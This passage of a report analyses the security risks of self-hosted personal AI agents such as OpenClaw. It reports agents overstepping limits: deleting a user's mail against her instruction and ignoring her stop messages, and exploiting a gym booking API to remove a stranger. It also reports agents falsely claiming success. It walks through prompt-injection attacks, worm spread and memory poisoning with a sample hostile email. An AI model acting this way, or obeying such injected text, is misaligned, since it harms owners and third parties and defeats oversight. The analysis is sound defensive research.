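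These companies controlled the model, the harness and the test machines, but they still didn't stop the agents before they reached someone else's computers. This weakens the idea that monitoring reliably prevents harm. The comparison with personal agents is loose, though, because OpenAI had told its models to attempt advanced attacks, while most owners ask for help with email. The companies did have records, so investigators could reconstruct what hundreds of agents had done and look for a motive, and the companies could change their procedures afterwards.

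In a fully local setup, the owner would have to do the same investigation. OpenClaw's transcripts contain most of the necessary information, but an owner whose agent reports success over Telegram has little reason to read them. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists insufficient auditing among the program's privacy problems and treats tracing an agent's actions as an open challenge.

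In a serious malfunction, an agent might also delete the transcripts, which are the only complete account of what it did. Unless the owner turns on the sandbox, OpenClaw's agents can reach files outside their own workspace, presumably including the transcripts. In an API setup, the developer may still have its part of the record for up to 30 days.

If the owner doesn't notice that the agent is causing harm, the next to find out would probably be the victim, or an email provider that sees a burst of spam. They would see an account or an internet address, but not the prompts that explain what happened. If the owner is the one causing the harm, these outsiders are the only people left who could report it.

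The argument is therefore strongest for deliberate misuse in fully local setups, where monitoring might otherwise have linked many requests. How much harm the loss of monitoring adds depends on what local models can do, which a later section covers. The argument is much weaker for everyday mistakes. If an agent deletes the wrong folder of emails, the developer's classifiers have little to detect, because deleting emails breaks no rule and the developer doesn't know which folder the owner meant.

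### The privacy case for self-hosting

Supporters of self-hosting see freedom from monitoring as a benefit. A personal agent reads medical letters, bank statements and family arguments, and a company that stores them for safety reasons can also leak them or have to hand them to a court. Much of this material comes from people who wrote to the owner and never agreed to let an AI company process their words. According to Anthropic, large companies have made similar objections, and wanted to keep their data on infrastructure they control and have only their own staff review flagged material. If a bank can reasonably ask for this, it's hard to see why a person can't.

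But self-hosting alone doesn't meet this demand. Alpha Insights' *Local Agents* (2026), an enthusiastic blog post about owning one's agent, concedes that an OpenClaw agent connected to Anthropic or OpenAI is "local, not private". Such an agent may even send the provider more data than a chatbot would. A chatbot user chooses what to paste in, whereas the agent sends its memory files and whatever its tools return, and sends them again at each step.

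An API setup has privacy advantages over a vendor's agent. The memory files, the full transcripts and usually the credentials stay on a machine the owner controls. By contrast, Anthropic stores transcripts of local Cowork and Claude Code sessions for six years by default for organisations that use its Compliance API, and keeps transcripts from its cloud-based Managed Agents until the customer deletes them. OpenClaw also lets owners choose a different model supplier for each agent, so someone could use one company for work email and another for everything else, and each would learn less about them.

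Running an open-weight model on an inference host improves privacy only if the host protects the text better than a model developer would, and the owner usually has to rely on the host's assurance that it does.

The privacy claim is mostly true for a fully local setup, because no model company receives the prompts. NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, promotes this setup in its guide to running Hermes Agent as a way to keep conversations private and avoid cloud fees. Owners still share their messages with the chat platform unless they talk to the agent directly on the machine. They also keep years of transcripts and working credentials on that computer, so their privacy depends on how well they protect it.

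## The credentials owners hand over and what agents do with them

The credentials on that computer determine what the agent can do in the owner's name. Some are tokens, strings of characters that let a program into an account without the password. Others are login sessions in a browser, or simply the rights that the owner's user account on the computer already has. Fortune (2026) reported in January that owners could let the agent manage calendars, shop online, read files, write emails and send WhatsApp messages. Nobody has measured how many owners grant each kind of access, but the usual kinds are these:

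| What the agent holds | What it allows | What else comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Email access | Reading, sending and usually deleting mail | Password-reset messages for the owner's other accounts |
| Calendar access | Adding, moving and cancelling appointments | Other people's names, addresses and plans |
| Signed-in browser | Whatever the owner can do on those sites | Purchases with a saved card |
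| API keys | Use of paid services at the owner's expense | A key usually works from any machine until someone cancels it |
| Chat accounts | Reading and sending messages | Private conversations with people who never agreed to this |
| Shell access (the command line) | Running programs and opening files with the owner's rights | Any other credentials stored on the disk |
| Payment card or crypto wallet | Spending or transferring money | Crypto transfers that nobody can reverse |
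| Paired phone | Camera, screen recording and location | Information about whoever is nearby |

Shell access matters most, because it can lead to nearly everything else in the table. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenClaw runs directly on the host machine with the same disk access as the person who installed it, and that it often stores API keys in unencrypted files. An agent with shell access can therefore read a key that the owner never meant to give it. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) examined OpenClaw's code as of February and found that the agent could also run an interactive terminal and control a browser.

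Companies call this sort of power "privileged access" and normally watch the accounts that have it more closely than others. *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026) puts OpenClaw in the same category. People who run it at home have to do that monitoring themselves.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

A program has ambient authority if every action it takes can use every permission it holds. Suppose an owner asks the agent to rename the photos in one folder. The command runs with all the owner's rights, and the operating system doesn't restrict it to that folder, so if the model gets the folder name wrong, it can rename the owner's tax records.

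On the test server in *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, OpenClaw had one skill that could read and send email and another that could transfer cryptocurrency. It could start both from the command line, so any task that needed the command line also gave it access to the wallet.

A confused deputy is a trusted program that misuses its authority for someone who lacks it. Suppose a tenant asks a landlord's agent for a list of last month's emails about the building. The tenant can't open the landlord's mailbox, but the agent can. If it sends the list, the tenant has in effect searched the mailbox. Nobody has stolen a password, and the mail company sees an ordinary request with a valid token.

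Conventional software can check who sent a request before acting on it. This is harder for an agent because the landlord's instructions and the tenant's email reach the model as text in the same prompt, which is also why hostile messages can manipulate the agent. Ambient authority makes this worse, since someone who gets the agent to take one action may be able to reach everything the agent has access to.

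### When owners set the limits

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, published in September 2026, has evidence on when owners decide what their agents can access. The researchers collected about 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw or its earlier names between 31 January and 26 April. They kept only the first-person accounts and had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini label each one by what the writer valued, whether they got it, and which part of the agent was involved. Their main analysis covers 73,093 posts.

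One group of posts concerned what the agent could access and who controlled that access. Writers got what they valued in 44% of these posts, compared with 55% of all posts. The risks they described were usually access they had granted rather than damage they had suffered. They had set this access when they installed the agent, not task by task. One writer had put OpenClaw on a rented server to keep it away from personal files.

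The finding about installation is less solid than the size of the dataset suggests. It comes from a close reading of 240 excerpts, only 40 of which were about access, and one researcher did the initial labelling. Reddit users in OpenClaw's first months were early adopters, and one person may have written many of the posts.

In the same reading, some owners changed the agent's access later, usually to add more. One was arranging a phone number for the agent and "access to a debit card with access to capital". So owners probably set permissions between tasks and rarely take them back. An agent would then still have the permissions it needed for its most demanding job while doing something as simple as moving a dentist appointment.

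### Harm with no attacker

Excess permissions can cause harm even when nobody tries to misuse them. To see what went wrong, we need to separate what the agent's access permitted, what the owner intended and what the agent did.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected OpenClaw to her main inbox. It ran on a Mac mini and had access to delete mail. Yue wanted only suggestions about what to archive or delete, and told the agent "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent began deleting anyway. She told it twice from her phone to stop, then ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes.

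Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted emails. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) reports that the researcher Kate Crawford spoke of an "entire inbox" at a technology conference. On the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page, the entry's title states only that the agent "tried" to delete her emails.

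Yue said the inbox was too big for the model's context window, so the harness summarised the earlier conversation and left out her instruction. The same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox too small to trigger a summary, so the test couldn't have revealed the problem. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, a rule in the agent's memory file would have survived the summary. The agent added one afterwards. Even with such a rule, the agent would have had permission to delete mail.

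The lost instruction explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after Yue sent two new messages telling it to stop. Commenters pointed out that a plain "stop" is a built-in OpenClaw command. Yue worded her two messages differently, so at least one of them probably reached the model as ordinary conversation, if it reached the model at all during the run.

Accidents like this can also happen without self-hosting. In September, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported an allegation that Claude Code, whose harness Anthropic controls, had destroyed a developer's work.

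Jack Luo's case, also from February, is less clear. Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, told his OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and "other platforms". The agent created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents seek partners for their owners, and began screening candidates. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), which carries the original AFP report, quotes him saying the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am".

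Luo's instruction arguably permitted this, since MoltMatch is another platform. He intended to explore what the agent could do, and hadn't expected it to look for a girlfriend or boyfriend. The agent filled a gap in a vague request with a public description of him. He did say he was looking for love, and the harm was slight, but he learned about the profile only after the agent had made it. (AFP also found a MoltMatch profile with photos of a Malaysian model who had never agreed to it. A professor whom AFP consulted thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account that used her photos, so the agent probably didn't choose them.)

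In the most detailed case from the second half of 2026, Andrew, who works for an Australian company that sells AI products, asked OpenClaw, running on Claude, to book him into a popular morning gym class. Within minutes it found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes months before booking should have opened. Andrew was also fourth on a waiting list and asked whether it could move him up. The agent removed the person in first place, which made Andrew third. He told it to put the person back, but it couldn't, according to a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *澳大利亚出现首例自主网络攻击事件，AI智能体越权破解健身房系统* (2026). At his request, the agent then wrote to the software company about the flaw.

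Andrew had permitted the agent to make bookings for him. He wanted a place in a class and asked about the waiting list, but he didn't tell the agent to remove anyone. The agent changed a stranger's booking, which Andrew himself had no right to do. *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API* (Jungco, 2026) traces this to a flaw in the API, the interface through which other programs use the booking system. A list of an agent's credentials therefore doesn't cover everything it can do, because the agent can also find permissions that other people's software grants by mistake.

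*AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) calls this Australia's first known autonomous cyber attack. TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) more carefully calls it the country's first reported case of an agent exploiting a live system during a routine task. Sharma and 凤凰网 both rely on a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, so they don't corroborate each other. If the account is right, the case also shows a limit of usage monitoring. The setup used an API, so Anthropic was in a position to receive the agent's commands, but the removal still went through.

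### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) draws on logs, whereas owners who post about an accident usually describe it from memory. The team set up six OpenClaw agents, four on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, with email, the chat platform Discord, persistent memory and unrestricted shell access. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them. The paper reports eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which the agents mostly held up.

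Several of the failures are examples of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. The researchers planted private details in a fictional owner's mailbox, and someone else then asked the agent Jarvis for them. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including the number and the bank details. After a non-owner claimed to be short of time, another agent, Ash, gave that person a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine that had nothing to do with the requester.

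Ash also accepted an impostor as its owner. When a researcher changed their Discord display name to the owner's in an existing channel, Ash noticed that the user ID was wrong and refused. In a new private channel, it had no record of this and accepted the name. It then deleted its own memory files on request and let the impostor reassign administrative access.

In the best-known case, a researcher who wasn't Ash's owner told it a fictional password in confidence, then pressed it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually proposed resetting the whole account. After the researcher approved twice, Ash wiped its own email setup and locked itself out of its mailbox. The owner had allowed Ash to manage its mail but wanted a working assistant. Ash reported that the password had been deleted, but it was still on the mail company's server.

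False reports like this occurred in several cases. They matter for oversight because an owner who talks to the agent by chat may see nothing else. Ordinary owners in the delegation study made the same complaint, and one warned that free models "quietly ship you a stub and move on".

Only a few of the problems arose without hostile pressure. Ash published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent, much as Luo's agent published a profile of him. When asked to keep checking a file, Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and announced "Setup Complete!" The researchers also got two agents to talk to each other for at least nine days, but the conversation used about 60,000 tokens, probably fewer than many agents use in a day of half-hourly checks. The scripts are more serious because the model's developer would not see that they were still running,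 and the chat history would not show it.

Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and didn't try to estimate how often agents fail. They gave the agents more freedom than a careful owner would, and invited experts to abuse it. The agents resisted some technical-looking tricks. One refused more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands, and it decoded a hidden instruction and declined to pass it on. The agents were easier to fool with an urgent deadline or a plausible request from a stranger, which is worrying because owners get many emails containing both. Newer models may cope better, though the gym case suggests that problems with the owner's intent remain.

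### Is broad access the point?

Supporters of these agents can reply that they are useful because they have broad access. OpenClaw's website, as Ahmed quotes it, advertises an agent that "clears your inbox, sends emails, manages your calendar, checks you in for flights". Each of these tasks requires permission to change something. An agent that can only read and suggest leaves the owner with most of the work, as a chatbot does.

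The delegation study supports this reply. In posts about what the agent could do on its own, writers got what they valued 77% of the time, and many said it had given them time back. Only about 2% of the posts that described any outcome were mainly about exposure to risk. These are Reddit posts by enthusiasts, and people can't report harm they haven't noticed. Still, if broad access routinely caused serious accidents, the posts should contain far more of them.

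Constant approval requests are an unattractive alternative too. In posts mainly about the work of supervising an agent, writers got what they valued only 29% of the time. One complained that a Mac mini kept asking permission to do what the owner had just told it to do. People who have to approve everything will probably start approving requests without reading them.

But the argument supports access to many accounts, which an agent can have without holding every permission during every task. Yue's request required an agent that could read her mail, but not one that could delete it before she had answered. If the email tool had blocked deletion until she approved a list, she would have lost a few seconds, and the missing instruction would have done no harm. One owner in the delegation study had a limit of this kind, "nothing sends without a human", and was happy with the agent's work.

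Luo's and Andrew's cases are harder to fix this way. An agent that joins websites has to be able to create profiles, and one that books classes has to be able to contact the booking system. Tighter permissions could have stopped Luo's agent from publishing anything without his approval, but it would then have had to ask him about each new site. Andrew's agent used an ordinary connection to a gym he wanted it to contact, so better software at the gym would have been the most reliable protection for the person on the waiting list.

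## Prompt injection through email and web pages

Summer Yue's and Andrew's agents caused harm without being attacked. Attackers can also cause harm through indirect prompt injection, by putting instructions into something an agent will read while it works, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. The attacker doesn't need a password or a connection to the owner's computer, and if the agent reads the owner's inbox, the attacker needs only the owner's email address.

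### Why the attack works

Before each step, the harness builds a prompt that puts the owner's request and any fetched text into a single sequence. As Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentWorm*, every part of that sequence can influence the model's output, whatever its source.

Harnesses label the parts of the model's input. OpenClaw, for example, gives the owner's messages one role and tool results another, and developers train models to treat the two differently. But the labels are part of the same sequence as the text they mark, and models learn to distinguish the roles with varying success. Nothing outside the model stops it from treating a sentence in a tool result as an instruction. By contrast, an operating system can deny a program access to a file regardless of the file's contents.

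Suppose an owner asks the agent to summarise today's email. The inbox includes a reply from the dental clinic and what looks like a delivery notice. Below the tracking number, the sender of the notice has added a line addressed to any assistant that handles the mailbox, claiming that the account holder wants the clinic's latest message sent to an archive address and that the summary shouldn't mention this.

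The harness runs the mail tool and adds all four messages to the sequence. The model may then write the summary, or it may first return a call to the email tool that would send the clinic's message to the archive address. If it does, the harness sends the email because the call is correctly formatted and the harness has no way to distinguish the owner's instructions from those in the delivery notice. On the next pass, the model writes a normal summary that tells the owner about the parcel but not about the email it sent.

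Telling the model to ignore every request in an email would make the agent much less useful. If a clinic writes "please reply to confirm", the owner probably wants the agent to reply. The model therefore has to judge which requests serve the owner, and an attacker can write one that appears to. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) attributes the problem to "untrusted inputs that the agent is expected to parse during normal work".

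Hostile text can also be in places the owner doesn't think of as messages. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an owner who asks for the last ten lines of a log file. One of those lines is an instruction to the agent to download and run a script, and not to inform the user.

### Three conditions for a leak

An injection can leak private information if the agent has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can influence, and has a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

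He applied it to a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that Microsoft runs itself. The security group Aim Labs reported the flaw in early 2025, and Microsoft has since fixed it. An attacker's text could make Copilot look up private data and put it into the address of a link, so that a click on the link sent the data to the attacker's server. The attack didn't require Copilot to have permission to send email, and it got past Microsoft's classifiers for detecting such instructions.

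A personal agent normally meets all three conditions because it can read the owner's mail and files, strangers can write to the mailbox, and it can send data out by email, chat or web request. A single task often involves all three. Jin and colleagues describe a request to summarise recent Slack conversations and make a to-do list. To do this, OpenClaw may collect messages from several channels, search the web and read local documents, all within one context window.

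The three conditions apply only to leaks. An attacker who wants to delete files or spend money needs only hostile text and an agent with the right tool, not private data or a way to send it out.

### Tests on OpenClaw

*LivePI*, from May 2026, has the most realistic test of ordinary channels. Besides the email account and cryptocurrency wallet already mentioned, its OpenClaw agent had working WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram accounts, and the researchers controlled all of them. They then tried 169 attacks with each of five models. The attacks had five goals:

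- find wallet details in the agent's files and email them out
- forward a summary of the inbox
- turn off the firewall and security updates
- download and run a script
- transfer cryptocurrency

Most of the attacks looked like routine office work. One technique put the harmful action at the end of an ordinary checklist, and another cited a series of made-up approvals for it. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each attack had succeeded, and also checked for real effects, such as sent emails and wallet transactions.

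| Where the hostile text was | Attacks per model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
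| All | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The totals depend heavily on the mix of channels. Of Claude Opus 4.6's 18 failures, 15 were in group chats and two involved code repositories. Only one of the 50 emails succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 10%.

The group-chat result comes mainly from a fault in the harness. OpenClaw passed messages from anyone in the group to the model with the role "user", the same role it gives the owner's messages. The attacker's account had never been paired with the agent and couldn't message it privately, but could reach it by mentioning it in the group. A better model would be of limited help, because the harness labels the stranger's messages as a user's.

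The earlier study by Wang and colleagues, from February 2026, found much higher rates, but with much weaker models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini. It used 131 skills from OpenClaw's public registry that could do harm, such as by sending email or moving money. The hostile text was in the result of the agent's first step and was meant to make the agent call one of these skills in the second. A plain instruction succeeded in 34% to 46% of trials, depending on the model, and several tricks combined succeeded in 53% to 67%.

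Putting delimiters around the untrusted text reduced the combined attack's success rate to between 26% and 34%. Surrounding the text with reminders of the real task reduced it more, to between 17% and 22%. Both defences are text that the model must interpret, which helps explain why neither stopped the attack completely. The study counted a call to the target skill as a success, a looser standard than that of *LivePI*, which requires the attacker's goal to be achieved.

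*AgentWorm*, first released in March as ClawWorm, shows how much more effective a web page attack can be when another agent promotes the page in conversation. In one test, an agent that the researchers had already infected shared a web address in a group channel and urged a second agent to copy instructions from the page into its own configuration. The infected agent could continue for up to eight turns and make up to three attempts. The attack worked against Kimi K2.5 in 37% of trials and against GLM-5 in 39%. In *LivePI*, where the models read a web tutorial once as reference material, none of the 50 attacks in the tutorial worked against either model.

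The two studies differ in other ways, including the attacker's goal, but persistent persuasion in a channel the agent trusts is probably much more dangerous than a hostile sentence on a web page. An agent that reads the web but belongs to no group chats would be exposed mainly to the weaker attack.

### What the model developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the share of indirect injection attacks the model failed to resist fell from 3.77% to 0.21% on the company's own tests. The security company Gray Swan ran an external test with 1,810 selected attacks on coding, tool use and computer use. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one succeeded was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

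The card also covers "dots", OpenAI's always-on agents, which, like OpenClaw, work across email and chat without waiting for instructions. OpenAI simulated 100 runs. In each run, a dot received 500 emails, 166 of them attacks, and none of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In another test, an attacking model repeatedly revised a single email based on the dot's responses, and all 2,638 valid attempts failed.

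These results are strong, but each running agent received a batch of 166 emails, so the 16,600 emails aren't independent tests. None of the 100 runs had a successful attack, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3% of runs.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also from September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. It also reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. That finding comes from a general audit of behaviour, but it's relevant here because hostile emails often contain invented approvals. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced successors to both models on 9 November.

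A model's resistance to prompt injection also varies with the task. VentureBeat, citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported that one attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical desktop without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

### How a home installation differs

Someone who connects OpenClaw to GPT-6 Astra gets the model's training but not the rest of the system that OpenAI tested. OpenAI wrote a policy for dots that tells the model when to ask the user for confirmation, and revised it after human testers found weaknesses. The policy may make little difference with Astra. In OpenAI's separate tests of unintended harm in office software, adding the standard confirmation policy cut Astra's rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%, though it more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's rate.

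Other differences are harder to dismiss. OpenAI acknowledges that dots still have known vulnerabilities but considers the launch appropriate, partly because attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive prompts or advanced techniques. OpenClaw owners often write permissive prompts themselves. Their configuration files commonly include instructions like "default to action, not permission", according to Zhang and colleagues. A test of the model in another harness also wouldn't cover OpenClaw's treatment of group messages.

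OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and uses versions of the same attacker in its own tests. The models may therefore resist GPT-Red's style of attack better than styles they weren't trained against. This makes the Gray Swan result useful, and it is noticeably worse than the results of OpenAI's own tests.

But in some respects the developers' tests are harsher than ordinary home use. The attacker in the dots tests knew the agent's task, its tools and its confirmation policy. Someone sending a mass email knows none of this about a particular owner's agent, and ordinary spam filters will catch some messages before the agent reads them. An owner who uses the same model and keeps the agent out of group chats may therefore do better than the test results suggest, but one who picks an old or cheap model could do far worse.

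### Why a low success rate still matters

An inbox can receive many hostile messages, and the attacker needs only one to work. Suppose each has a 1% chance of success and the agent reads 200 of them. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 200 fail is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

At the 0.21% failure rate from OpenAI's tests, the same calculation gives about 34%. Nobody has measured how many hostile messages a typical agent reads, so 200 is only an illustration.

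The outcomes are unlikely to be independent, however, because a model that resists the first copy of an email will probably resist the other 199. Some owners' agents are also more vulnerable than others. In the extreme case, 1% of agents obey every hostile message and the other 99% obey none. The average success rate is still 1%, but 200 messages compromise only 1% of agents instead of 87%. More generally, when agents differ in vulnerability, using the average rate overstates the share that repeated attacks will compromise.

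The retry results in *AgentWorm* show the size of this effect. The table compares the measured success rate after up to three attempts with the rate expected from first-attempt success if attempts were independent.

| Model | First attempt | Three attempts, if independent | Up to three attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 62% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 90% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 86% | 56% |
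| Nemotron 3 Super | 46% | 84% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 22% | 53% | 40% |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that repeated attempts weaken a model's defences. But independent attempts would have produced a larger rise, so it's more likely that some attacks work on a given model and others keep failing. The rise was also smaller partly because the worm stopped retrying once it had written itself into the configuration file, even if a later step failed. Early stopping can't explain the results for GLM-5 and Nemotron, since the worm completed even the writing step in only about two-thirds of trials.

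The desktop test of Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat reported shows the same pattern over more attempts. The success rate was 17.8% per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed at least once 79% of the time within eight attempts and practically 100% of the time within 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%.

Assuming that attempts are independent can also understate the risk, because attackers can learn. OpenClaw is free, so an attacker can install it, connect a popular model, test emails on it and send strangers only the ones that work. The risk then depends on the success rate of the attacker's best email, which may be far above a benchmark's average.

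If an attacker sends one message to 50,000 agents and the average success rate is 0.1%, the expected number of victims is 50, whether or not the agents fail independently. But many owners run the same harness with the same few models, so their agents can share a vulnerability, and the actual number could be close to zero or in the thousands.

### Injections that last

The delivery notice in the earlier example could do more lasting damage if it included something for the agent to remember. Suppose it includes a statement that the account holder likes all clinic mail copied to the archive address, and the agent saves this in USER.md. The next session starts with that file in the prompt but without the delivery notice, which might have made the statement look suspicious. It now reads like any other preference of the owner's, and it stays in USER.md even if the owner deletes the email.

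OpenClaw's scheduled checks make prompt injection easier to miss. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, which *LivePI* cites, found that text the agent reads during background work can enter its memory without the owner being notified. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) presents a benchmark for this kind of memory injection, built with simulated emails.

*AgentWorm* measured how long such changes last in 90 trials, in which an agent was restarted five times after the hostile instructions had entered its configuration file. The instructions were still there after every restart, and the agent carried them out again after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on how they had arrived.

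Wang and colleagues got agents to change a chosen entry in long-term memory in 60% to 72% of cases, again with their older models. The attacker gave the instruction directly, as a user would, so an attack by email might well succeed less often.

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested 12 attack scenarios on a live OpenClaw agent with four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It divided what an agent stores into capabilities (its skills), identity (the files about its character and its owner) and knowledge (its memories), and found ways to poison all three. Protecting the files blocked 97% of the malicious changes but also blocked legitimate ones. The agent needs to save new facts from emails to be useful, and the harness can't easily distinguish a new fact from a planted one.

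### Spread between agents

A stored instruction can also include a command to pass it on to other agents. In 2024 the security researchers Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this with Morris II, a prompt that copied itself between simple email assistants in a test environment. *AgentWorm* demonstrated the same behavior with unmodified OpenClaw agents that could run commands and kept their configuration between sessions.

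The attack starts when an infected agent welcomes a newcomer to a shared channel and suggests some setup steps. It writes them out in the channel, links to a web page that contains them, or recommends a skill that installs them. If the newcomer adds the steps to its configuration file, they run at each restart and cause it to suggest the same steps to others.

Across 2,250 trials with five models, the whole cycle of writing, running and passing on the instructions succeeded 63% of the time, ranging from 40% for Kimi K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax M2.5. The skill was the most effective route, at 82%. Chains of infection continued for up to five agents, the most the researchers tested. When each agent had to write out the instructions itself, the wording became vaguer with each copy and the chains ended after three agents on average.

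Some agents refused to run the harmful command but still passed the instructions on. An owner who checked only for damage on their own computer would miss this. An adapted version of the worm succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, compared with 91% for the equivalent route on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes Agent scans new skills for dangerous patterns, so the researchers had to rewrite theirs to get past the scan.

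Zhang and colleagues then projected an epidemic among 40,000 agents, in which nearly all would be infected if owners cleaned up only 5% of infections per round of contact. This projection is much weaker evidence than the trials because it assumes that every agent contacts five others in each round and that all agents mix evenly. Many personal agents communicate only with their owner, so a worm can't reach them through shared channels. In the same model, the infection dies out if each agent has just one contact and owners clean up half of infections per round. OpenClaw's sandbox also stopped the worm completely in the researchers' tests, though owners have to turn it on.

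### Demonstrations and real attacks

All of these successes are demonstrations. *LivePI* used real services, but its researchers owned the accounts and the money. *AgentWorm* ran its agents on isolated private networks. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), which studies how worms spread across different agent programs, also used controlled environments, and its researchers reported their findings to the programs' maintainers. The Copilot flaw affected a widely used product, but researchers reported it, and a report of a flaw doesn't show that criminals used it.

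Owners' reports come closer to real use. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw and found 162 relevant to security. In these posts and in security issues on GitHub, they found 521 instances of weaknesses, mostly poor access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection and unsafe execution. They counted weaknesses that people had described, which can include worries and bugs that nobody has exploited, so the number of confirmed break-ins could be far smaller.

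Successful attacks may also go unrecorded. In the inbox example, the owner would see a normal summary, and neither the mail company nor the model's developer could easily tell that the owner hadn't asked for the email. Thefts from cryptocurrency wallets would be harder to overlook, so the lack of a well-documented wave of them is some evidence that attackers aren't yet using prompt injection on a large scale, but it is little evidence that they aren't quietly copying private mail.

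### Whether the flaw can be fixed

According to SuperAlign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned that prompt injection may never be fully solved in the model itself, because current designs can't reliably separate data from instructions. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) cites the NCSC's 2025 post on the subject, *Prompt Injection Is Not SQL Injection (It May Be Worse)*.

SQL injection is an older attack in which text that someone types into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. Training makes a model less likely to follow the wrong instructions, but it doesn't create a separate channel for data.

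The newer results don't contradict the NCSC's claim about whether the risk can reach zero, because the system cards only measure how far it has fallen. The drop from 27.0% to 8.5% in the Gray Swan test is substantial progress between two models from the same company, and the clean record of OpenAI's dots is better than many people would have expected from the benchmarks of early 2026. But a low failure rate doesn't guarantee that future attacks will fail, and attackers can use better models too.

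Random hostile emails are probably now a minor threat to an agent that runs on one of the best models, but a serious one to an agent on a model like those in the February study. A determined attacker who targets one person and can test emails in advance is a greater threat, especially if the agent can empty a wallet or forward a whole mailbox. Some of the worst results can be fixed without better models. For example, OpenClaw's maintainers could stop labelling strangers in a group chat as users, a practice that led to 15 of Claude Opus 4.6's 18 failures in *LivePI*.

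## Exposed control ports, software flaws and malicious add-ons

Besides the group-chat fault, OpenClaw's harness has weaknesses that let an attacker take over an agent without deceiving the model. An attacker can connect directly to the gateway, or publish a harmful skill and wait for owners to install it. Nearly all the evidence concerns OpenClaw, which has had far more scrutiny than Hermes Agent.

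### How a gateway ends up on the internet

The gateway carries out commands from anyone it accepts as the owner. Owners who want to reach it from elsewhere sometimes set it to accept connections from any network the machine is on, not just from software on the same machine. A home router usually still blocks strangers, but anyone can connect to a gateway set up this way on a rented server with a public address.

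Accounts of the gateway's default setting conflict. SiliconANGLE (2026) and Techzine, both reporting SecurityScorecard's research, said the gateway listened on all connections unless the owner restricted it. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) and OpenClaw's documentation describe a gateway that listens only to its own machine. Ready-made installations on rented servers may have used a wider setting, which would explain the difference.

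*Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) reports that OpenClaw's gateway had authentication switched off by default until late January 2026. A password would have kept most strangers out. When Fogel and Cohen set up a decoy gateway, attackers were sending it commands in OpenClaw's own protocol within hours, so at least some of them were targeting OpenClaw specifically.

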